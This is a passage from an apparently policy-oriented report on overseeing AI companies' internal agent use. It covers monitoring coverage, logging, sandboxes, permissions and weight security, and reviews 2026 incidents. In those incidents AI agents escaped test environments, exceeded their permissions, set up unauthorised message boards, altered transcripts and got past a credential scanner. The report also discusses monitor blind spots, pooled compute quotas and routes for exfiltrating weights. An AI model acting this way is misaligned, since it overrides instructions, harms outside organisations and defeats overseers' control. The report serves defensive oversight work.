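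According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Anthropic has also said that it sometimes updates its filters without checking how many real alarms the new version discards. So Anthropic itself may not know what share of attacks reaches a reviewer. This complicates the idea that outsiders mainly lack access. Even an assessor with every relevant document would find no reliable figure, because nobody has produced one. To measure this share, the assessor would need permission to send synthetic attacks through the whole live pipeline and time to see which ones reached a reviewer.

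GovAI asks companies to publish four numbers:

- the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the first number involving synthetic attacks and the one after it are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. With all four numbers, an outsider could fill in most of the calculation of *c*, *d* and *r*, but would still need to know how long it takes to stop an agent once someone has escalated the case.

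### The coverage claim and the July tests

The cybersecurity tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors missed in July were large. METR found that OpenAI had started experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models involved as "operating under reduced safeguards".

The 0.1% figure may have been correct despite the gap. OpenAI may have counted only coding agents and left tests out. The tests may have been a small enough part of all traffic to fit within the 0.1%. Another, weaker monitor may have covered them, and so they would count as monitored. Or the figure may have been accurate when OpenAI published it and out of date by July. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the published record doesn't show which is right.

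Tests of dangerous abilities need especially close monitoring, because the company is deliberately asking a model to do things it must not do elsewhere, and may have loosened some safeguards to get an accurate result. A monitoring programme built around everyday work can easily miss these tests. Staff may think of a test as a measurement rather than a deployment, so the team that runs the tests may never add them to the list of agents to monitor.

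OpenAI changed its monitoring arrangements in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes OpenAI's work to strengthen monitoring at all stages of training. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring requirements now extend to training and tests in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI presents wider monitoring of agents' reasoning as a way to increase oversight of the whole system. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also reports continuous monitoring.

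These changes address the known gap, but someone still has to decide which models are "sufficiently capable", and a model just below the line would run under the old rules. A fast agent could also do a lot in the 30 minutes before an alert. In the earlier OpenAI example, a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began to review it, which suggests that review may take longer than the alert.

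### The records that investigators received

The tests did at least leave records. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission and used to communicate. Few outsiders have seen such detailed records of a company's agents, and the condition of these records gives some idea of what an assessor can expect.

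OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the first set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a much simpler search, for any agent that had interacted with the board, and shared 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

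METR's first draft report had already noted doubts about whether the records were complete. METR could estimate how much was missing because it could compare the transcripts with another record, the board. An assessor who receives only a company's selection of transcripts cannot make this comparison. METR's experience also suggests that a company can unintentionally leave out most of the relevant activity by searching only for what it already understands about an incident.

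With the larger set, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, which is where the figure of about 10% missing comes from. The set included nearly all the agents, and those included accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most of their transcripts lacked small parts, and some broke off early. Charnock, Williams and colleagues attribute the loss to technical causes: resets of the containers (the isolated environments in which the agents ran) and runs that ended prematurely. The estimate is rough because it rests on a random sample of 100 messages, which leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. It also covers only activity connected with the board, since METR had no way to count the activity of agents that never used it.

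METR also estimated that agents had deliberately made some entries inaccurate in over 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90 of them. The share of inaccurate entries would be far smaller. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It looked for subtler or larger ones and found none, but it could not rule them out, because a sufficiently skilful alteration would leave no trace in the transcript. METR doubts that this happened because it would have expected to see some cases of intermediate skill as well, and there weren't any.

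Agents could also have changed the messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had obtained administrator permissions on the machines that held it. METR considers this unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it. Copying each message to a separate system as it came in would have removed the doubt.

The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated the timestamps and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Approximate times are good enough for describing what happened, but less useful for judging whether a monitor could have intervened soon enough, because a few minutes may change the answer.

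Reading all the material was nearly as hard as obtaining it. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made its conduct look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Companies that use a model to monitor other copies of itself face the same difficulty every day, usually with less human attention to each case than METR could give.

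### The case for logging everything

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that companies should, at a minimum, log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards for signs of scheming, and follow up anything worrying. This standard doesn't require live monitoring, though the essay expects real-time control to become necessary before long. It also advises readers to assume that a company can't see how its staff use its models unless the company says otherwise. That may be too pessimistic about OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, but it is reasonable for the many companies that have published nothing about their monitoring.

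Complete logs let a company re-examine what its agents did in the past. If researchers develop a better monitor next year, the company can run it over this year's records and may find sabotage that the old monitor missed. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists gradual, hard-to-see deterioration among the difficulties of monitoring AI agents, and old logs give engineers a baseline for noticing it. Stored records also let a company decide after an incident which questions to ask. Because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning from the July tests, it could later run monitors over the transcripts to look for severe deception. Its researchers told METR that these scans had found nothing notable so far.

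Some patterns also show up only across many records, such as a hundred agents leaving notes for one another in a shared folder, where any single note would look harmless. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise places the first signs well before the attack. A regular search of the logs for agents communicating with one another might have led OpenAI to close the channel in June. But if staff already knew about the habit and did not treat it as urgent, the search might have made no difference, because the company needed to improve its response more than its records.

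Logging all internal use raises a privacy objection, because the logs contain whatever employees type. That may include half-formed ideas, complaints about colleagues, or medical questions, and employees who expect their managers to read it will be more guarded or use other tools. The objection is stronger for chats than for agents, because an agent that works alone for six hours produces a long record in which the employee wrote only the first paragraph. A company can protect privacy by having software read the logs first, showing reviewers only the flagged passages, and forbidding the use of logs in performance reviews. Removing sensitive material from the logs is riskier. For example, if a company automatically deletes passwords, an investigator may be unable to tell which one an agent used.

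The log collects a company's code, research plans and failed experiments in one place, so a thief who copied it would learn a great deal. It may also contain the monitors' verdicts, which would show an agent what gets flagged. These risks are reasons to guard the log closely and keep agents away from it, but they are a weak argument against having one.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues accept that disclosing how a company uses and safeguards its internal models could reveal its working methods to competitors and help attackers or misaligned models get round the safeguards. They recommend that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. OpenAI did something close to this when it let the investigators read complete transcripts but limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. This works for one investigation by people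 the company trusts, but everyone else has to rely on those people's judgement.

Storing agents' logs is a small expense, but analysing them can be expensive. Suppose 30,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second continuously. They produce about 130 billion tokens a day, or roughly half a terabyte of plain text. Recording what the agents read as well might multiply this by ten or more, but storage would still be a small expense for a company that can afford to run the agents. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or around $300 per transcript. At that rate, a close reading of 30,000 transcripts would cost about $9 million. Routine monitoring would cost far less per transcript, because METR went over the same material many times and also analysed the message board.

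Because storing logs costs less than reading them closely, it makes sense to keep everything and read selectively. A company can run a cheap monitor over the whole log, read a random sample closely, and save the most thorough analysis for cases that look suspicious. Only the random sample can uncover misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. None of this will stop an agent that can do serious damage in a few minutes, so the company also has to limit what the agent can reach.

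## Sandboxes, permissions and credentials

Limits on what an agent can reach keep working when a monitor misses something or a reviewer arrives too late. Companies use five main kinds:

- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, that separates the agent's programs from the machine they run on.
- Egress controls limit which outside addresses the agent can contact and how much data it can send there.
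- Tool permissions set out which actions the agent may take, such as reading a file, changing it or starting a job.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that the agent may use them.
- Computing quotas cap how many processors the agent can use, and for how long.

Sandboxes, egress controls and narrow permissions each leave gaps when used alone. A sandbox does little good if the agent inside it holds a credential for an important system and the network lets it reach that system. Egress controls can stop an agent from sending a file outside the company, but not from corrupting it. Narrow permissions no longer restrict an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the machine that enforces them.

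Quotas on computing power matter because an agent needs processors to keep running. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that an agent could use unauthorised computing power to sustain or expand its activity without anyone knowing, and they cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal use. Even with a quota for each agent, many agents could together use a large amount of spare computing power. Suppose each of 1,000 agents may use 60 GPU-hours a day (a GPU is the type of processor that trains and runs models) but needs only 48. Together, they could use the spare 12,000 GPU-hours to run 500 GPUs around the clock without any agent exceeding its quota.

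Limits and monitors work best together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company's monitoring stops 71% of harmful actions, as in an earlier example, and its limits make 90% of harmful actions impossible. If the two are independent, about 3% of attempts succeed (0.29 × 0.10). If the monitoring stops none of the actions that remain possible, 10% succeed. The true figure may well be closer to 10%, because an agent that leaves its sandbox may also leave the area that the monitors cover.

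Companies have published little about which agents work under which limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its internal agents run under various combinations of sandboxes and lists of permitted websites, with only some agents in sandboxes. OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that run untrusted code, including model-written code. An outsider can't tell from either statement what a particular agent can reach, or whether staff follow the policy.

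### The least access for one experiment

Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, under which an account gets only the access its task requires. An agent might need to change the training code for a small model and launch an experiment to see whether the change helps.

| Step | Least access | Why the agent may soon need more |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | One code repository, read-only | The problem turns out to be in a library that other teams maintain |
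| Edit the code | Its own working copy, with no right to merge changes into the main code | Each merge waits for a person |
| Install software | Approved packages from an internal store | The experiment needs a package that nobody has approved |
| Read data | One dataset, read-only | A fair comparison needs a second dataset |
| Launch the experiment | One type of job, up to 60 GPU-hours | The first run crashes, and the agent has to log in to the machine to see why |
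| Save the results | One folder | The team wants the results in its Slack channel |
| Prove its identity | A credential that expires after a few hours | The job waits in a queue for two days |

Granting any one request in the last column is reasonable and saves someone an hour or two. But an agent that gets all of them can change a library that other teams rely on, install unapproved software, log in to training machines and post messages outside its sandbox, all with a credential that lasts for days. A different person may have approved each request, in which case nobody decided that a single agent should have all of this access.

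An agent that can launch experiments can in effect use the permissions of the jobs it launches, because those jobs run code that the agent has just edited. If training jobs can read every dataset and saved model on a cluster, so, in effect, can an agent that writes a job's code. The company therefore has to restrict the job as well as the agent, or have someone review the code before it runs. An outsider who received an accurate list of only the agents' own permissions would underestimate what the agents can do.

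Restricting the type of access is often less disruptive than restricting the amount. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to a live system. A company can also divide the work, so that one agent edits code, another reviews it, and a third controls access to sensitive data. This keeps each agent's access narrow, but handovers between agents take time and lose context. A single agent with broad access is easier to set up and probably gets more done, so a company in a hurry has good reason to prefer it.

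### The comparison with human insiders

Companies protect themselves against customers and employees in different ways. A cloud provider doesn't need to trust its customers, because fixed limits in the software stop them from reading each other's files, whatever commands they type. Its engineers need much broader access to do their jobs, so the provider relies more on people to check what they do. A second engineer approves sensitive commands, colleagues review code, and security staff look into odd behaviour.

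Research agents need access more like an engineer's than a customer's. If a company gives them only a few locked-down tools, they may not be able to do much research. It is unclear how far better tools would solve this problem. If most research tasks follow a few patterns, such as training a given model with new settings, the company could offer each pattern as a safe, ready-made action. Debugging is harder to handle this way because the engineer doesn't know in advance where the fault is.

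A team of ten engineers can check one another's sensitive commands, but people can't do this for 30,000 agents. Agents are also harder to deter than employees. An employee caught stealing may lose the job and face prosecution, so most employees never try, and those who do rarely get a second attempt. A company can shut down an agent, but unless it also changes or withdraws the model, it will soon start thousands more with the same tendencies. Agents get the most repeated attempts during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and the tests favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles.

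Two-person approval also assumes that two people are unlikely to share a bad intention. Two copies of one model may well share one, so approval by a second copy adds less protection than approval by a second engineer.

In other respects agents are easier to manage than people. A company can record everything an agent does and put it in staged situations without warning, which few employees would accept. It can also rerun the agent many times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person, and withdraw all its access within seconds.

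The insider comparison also draws attention to agents that intend harm, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly did harm through carelessness while trying to finish an assigned task. Limits on access work against both kinds of agent, which is a good reason to rely on them when nobody can establish what a model intends.

### Rules that check each action

A company can also check each action just before it happens. Charnock and colleagues describe Google's policy engines, which compare each proposed action with predefined rules and allow it, block it or require the user's confirmation. For the research agent, such rules might allow edits to its own working copy, block attempts to read saved models, and require confirmation for a job that exceeds its quota.

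Confirmation depends on people paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and that users pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show that users approved anything dangerous. But when most requests are harmless, it is harder to stay alert for the dangerous ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who handles 50 a day will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days, after approving nearly everything in between.

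Both Anthropic and OpenAI now use models for some approvals, and both later tested these models on their own incidents. Anthropic found that its automatic approver would have blocked two of the three incidents it examined. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its version would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Neither company was using its approver in the tests where the incidents occurred. The results are encouraging, but each company chose the cases and already knew what had gone wrong. A different Anthropic monitor missed one of the incidents because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An approver that reads the agent's reasoning may be misled in the same way.

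Changes to permissions need their own record. An investigator can learn from an activity log that an agent read a confidential dataset and that the system allowed it, but not whether anyone intended to allow it. To find that out, the investigator needs to know who requested the access, who approved it, for what task, what the setting was before, and when the access was due to end. Charnock and colleagues include records of permission changes among the things an assessor could inspect.

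The same record shows whether permissions are gradually loosening. If staff grant agents 30 temporary exceptions a week and forget to withdraw 10% of them, after a year the agents have 156 permissions that nobody intended to be permanent. An assessor could find these without running any tests, by comparing the current settings with the record. A permission with no entry would be more worrying, because an agent might have changed its own access. Like the activity log, this record has to be out of the agents' reach.

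### How limits failed in 2026

In 2026 agents got past their limits at several organisations. The table leaves out how they did it.

| Case | Intended limit | Kind of failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Isolated test environments with no direct internet access | Unknown flaws in a shared service, and one credential for many workloads | A security alert on 19 July, which OpenAI connected with Hugging Face the next day |
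| Anthropic, four incidents from January onwards | Sealed test environments at an outside partner | A misconfiguration that left internet access open | Reviews of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta, August press report | An isolated test environment | A misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet | Unclear |
| OpenAI's long-running model, account published in July | A sandbox that blocked outside access, and an instruction to post results only on Slack | A weakness in the sandbox, which the model searched for | Monitoring during a limited internal trial |
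| UK AI Security Institute, July | Attacks on simulated networks only, with internet access for tools | Instructions that didn't explain how agents could use the internet | Monitoring that picked up unusual data transfers |

OpenAI's test environment let agents install software through an internal service so that they would not need the public internet, but agents used that service to get out of the environment. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the service, which let agents in separate containers set up their message board on it.

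OpenAI had several chances to end the tests before agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. The responders took the affected installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws they knew of. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, but OpenAI had kept the connection that made those flaws dangerous. The next day agents found another flaw in the same type of service.

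After discovering the link on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation, cut its research containers off from the shared service, and initially denied them all outbound network access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. OpenAI based its new design on the assumption that an attacker may take over any single machine or service. High-risk workloads must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. It is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, which might have helped the staff on call in June.

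According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they were not. The models gained access to the real systems of three organisations without having to break out of anything. Anthropic discovered this in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

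The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went undetected for longer, about seven months.

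Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so a single wrong setting was enough to defeat it. It has since installed a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also moved high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. Anthropic checked recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to outside systems being compromised.

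Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April, three months before it learned of the incidents. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those at third parties. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap.

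How much the configuration was to blame is disputed. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, and it now also attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two explanations are compatible, because the open connection made the harm possible and the models' tendencies determined how they used it.

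Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. Charnock and colleagues, citing the broadcaster NPR, describe a misconfigured environment that let a Meta model reach the internet and compromise another company's systems during cybersecurity testing. The case is further evidence that misconfigurations are common, but readers can learn little from it about remedies because the brief account doesn't cover how Meta discovered the problem or what it changed.

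OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the long-running model got past its limits during internal use, outside any hacking test. The model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and published them there. On another task, a scanner blocked the model's use of a credential, and the model got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

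OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

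In one of the cases that the safeguards missed, the model connected to other machines under its user's account without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach machines that belonged to other employees. This suggests that the agent had much of its user's access, well beyond what the task required, and that an ordinary boundary between employees' accounts blocked the agent after the monitor had failed.

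### What testing the model could have shown

An outsider with inference access could have given these models long, frustrating tasks in a simulated environment beforehand, and might have seen them look for ways around a restriction. Anthropic ran tests like this after its incidents. In a replica of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because it is uncertain about the set-up.

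But Anthropic knew by then what to test for. Its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and none had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. OpenAI's existing tests also missed the long-running model's failures. Outsiders with less time seem unlikely to have found the right test first. They may not even have had the chance to test the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had built it as an internal prototype and did not intend to release it.

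Testing the public product could even have misled outsiders. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. The research tests used much lighter instructions, so an outsider testing through the product would have measured the model's tendency under conditions very different from the ones that mattered.

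Questioning the model would not have revealed that many workloads shared a credential, that a supposedly sealed machine was online, or that staff would let a suspicious test continue. Some of these facts were easy to check from inside. For example, anyone with permission to run a command on one of Irregular's test machines could have tried to open a public website. For the misconfigurations, infrastructure access would have been far more useful than deeper access to the model. The case is weaker for the OpenAI incident, because nobody knew about the flaws, including the software's developer. An assessor could still have questioned the shared credential and the reliance on one service, but might not have persuaded OpenAI to change them.

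### Failures in outsiders' own environments

The incidents of 2026 give little reason to think that companies can reduce these risks by having outsiders run the dangerous tests elsewhere. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments that Irregular had built. On 29 July, OpenAI learned from Irregular that an OpenAI model had also reached the internet from an Irregular environment and broken into a real website (OpenAI, 2026). The fictional target in the exercise happened to share its name with a real domain.

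The UK AI Security Institute's case was different because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. It counted 19 events as outside the scope of the test, of which two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's models. The tests started on 25 July, and the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. This was much quicker than in Anthropic's cases, where months passed. Monitoring network traffic appears to have partly made up for the gap in the instructions.

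These cases also count against giving outsiders a replica of companies' systems. Whoever hosts a replica with realistic agents and weakened safeguards has to provide strong containment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to run tests without internet access by default and to keep the keys for reaching the model outside the sandbox. Before each evaluation, it asks them to verify the configuration and have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it doesn't. Small evaluators may struggle to meet these conditions and could find it easier to work inside a company's own secured environment.

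### Independent checks on permissions

Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of agents' security controls and permissions. They suggest instructing capable models to try to escape the company's real sandboxes, then recording whether anyone notices and how long it takes. Assessors could also check whether an agent that takes over a supporting service can reach the internet from there, which was the weakness at OpenAI. Companies may be reluctant, because details of sandboxes and network rules would help an attacker.

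The work outsiders have published since then covers permissions only in part. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing inside OpenAI that focused on monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers also identified a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the changes that followed the Hugging Face incident.

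*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal report, without any inspection of live systems. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, which may partly reveal how the test environments were set up.

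Even after the Hugging Face incident, the METR and Redwood investigators could not directly access the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers. Companies evidently can let outside specialists examine a failure of this kind, but nobody appears to have published an independent assessment devoted to what internal agents are permitted to do.

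## Security of model weights

Sandboxes, permissions and monitors restrain an agent only while it runs on the company's machines. Someone who copies a model's weights can run them elsewhere without these controls. The company then cannot log the copy's actions, monitor its reasoning, withdraw its credentials or shut it down. The new holder can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

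In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains why it focused on weights rather than a company's other secrets. Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms and enormous computing power, and RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A thief who has the weights needs only processors and a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $100,000 would buy at least 20 billion tokens of unsupervised work.

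### Outsiders, staff and agents

An outside thief has to break in before stealing model weights. RAND lists 38 attack methods, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. An employee, by contrast, may already have an account and know where the company keeps the weights. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one.

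An AI agent may not need to break in to copy a model's weights. If its job is to launch training runs or repair the servers that run models, it may have a legitimate reason to read or move the weights, and a harmful copy could look like a routine backup. To run the copy outside the company, the agent would also have to find processors. Inside the company, it might run the copy on spare processors, creating an internal rogue deployment. No data would leave the network in that case, so the company could discover the copy only by looking for unexplained files and processor use.

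Companies can lack records of what agents do near sensitive systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, so the agent and the subagents it started ran unmonitored. One subagent deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check. Nothing in the account suggests that an agent accessed model weights, but copying a file would have been much harder to notice than deleting jobs.

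### Approval, keys, allowlists and segmentation

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the most detailed public description of weight protections, and it covers some of the more than 100 new controls.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief therefore can't reach the weights just by taking over one employee's account. This protection is weaker if the second person approves requests without thinking about them. Anthropic's records could show how many requests approvers refuse and how many they accept within seconds, but outsiders don't have those records.

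A physical security key protects against a thief who has tricked someone into revealing a password, but it does little against the employee who owns the key. AI agents can't press a button on a device, so they log in with software credentials, and the company has to decide separately which automated accounts may access the weights.

Allowlisting means that a computer runs only approved programs. According to Anthropic, allowlisting and software that watches for suspicious behaviour together block less sophisticated malware on company devices. Allowlisting probably restricts a research agent less than it restricts a virus, because the agent can do most of its work through an approved program that runs whatever code the agent writes.

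Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the connections between them, so that a thief who takes over a laptop doesn't automatically reach the machines that hold the weights. It fails if someone has left another copy in a less protected part. Taking such a copy is one of RAND's 38 methods. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though companies will probably confine them to data centres over time.

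RAND suggests making model weights hard to copy, even for people with permission to use the model. Most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole weights file, so a company can give staff and agents an interface that returns answers but doesn't let them copy the file. Some engineers will still need the file itself, but far fewer people and agents need it than use the model.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

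An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. It takes advantage of their size. A password or a research plan can leave in a fraction of a second at almost any speed, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the total rate at which data can leave:

*time = size ÷ total outgoing rate*

A terabyte is a million megabytes, so at one megabyte a second it takes a million seconds to leave.

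| Size of the copy | Total outgoing rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 1 terabyte | 10 megabytes a second | 1.2 days |
| 1 terabyte | 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 5 terabytes | 10 megabytes a second | 5.8 days |

The limit only delays a theft. If nobody notices the transfer, the thief at one megabyte a second finishes on the twelfth day. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual transfers from its test environment three days after its tests began. With a similar delay, a company would interrupt the 11.6-day theft after about a quarter of the file had gone, but would notice the 1.2-day theft almost two days after it finished. Anthropic took months to discover the intrusions from its partner's test machines, and no limit in the table would have helped with so long a delay. A company presumably watches its weights more closely than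 a partner's test machines, but to judge the limit, an outsider would need to know how much more closely.

Ordinary traffic makes a theft harder to notice. If the company's servers legitimately send out 100 megabytes a second, a theft at one megabyte a second raises the total by 1%, which may be well within the normal variation. A thief who slows to a tenth of a megabyte a second needs 116 days to take a terabyte of weights. The company may have a newer model by then, but the old one could still be dangerous. A company therefore has to limit the total data that leaves over weeks as well as the speed, and know what each flow of data is for. Anthropic says it had to work out how data leaves its internal systems to build its limits, and that this also improved its detection and response.

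The calculation is valid only if the outgoing rate includes every channel. Ten channels limited to one megabyte per second each can together transmit a terabyte in 1.2 days. Someone could also carry the weights out of the building without using any bandwidth, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can halve the transfer time by compressing the weights to half their size.

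A thief who controlled the servers might try to send out the weights in place of the model's answers. The 30,000 agents in the earlier storage example would write about half a terabyte of text a day. If that text has to leave the environment that holds the weights, the limit on outgoing data can't be lower than about six megabytes a second. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reports a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The stated aim is to ensure the integrity of its models' output, but a reliable check of this kind would also make it harder to send out other data in place of answers.

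In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. It expected the rates to eventually become low enough that taking the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Its August 2026 risk report also lists egress limits among its ten controls for protecting weights. Anthropic's public descriptions give no rates or detection times, so an outsider can't calculate whether the actual limits would prevent someone from taking the weights before being noticed.

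### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could be expected to withstand. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5, the highest, into detailed requirements. It describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

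RAND asked its experts how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class of attacker. They judged eight methods likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that had blocked everything a criminal group could do might still be vulnerable to those eight. The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. RAND thinks the feasibility ratings may be too low, because many advanced attacks never become public.

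No company's actual security level is public. The speaker in *Security* could give only a personal estimate. Anthropic comes closest to disclosing its level by stating which attackers its AI Safety Level 3 standard is meant to stop. That standard is part of Anthropic's own scale, so meeting it is not the same as reaching RAND's level 3.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hacking groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
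| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

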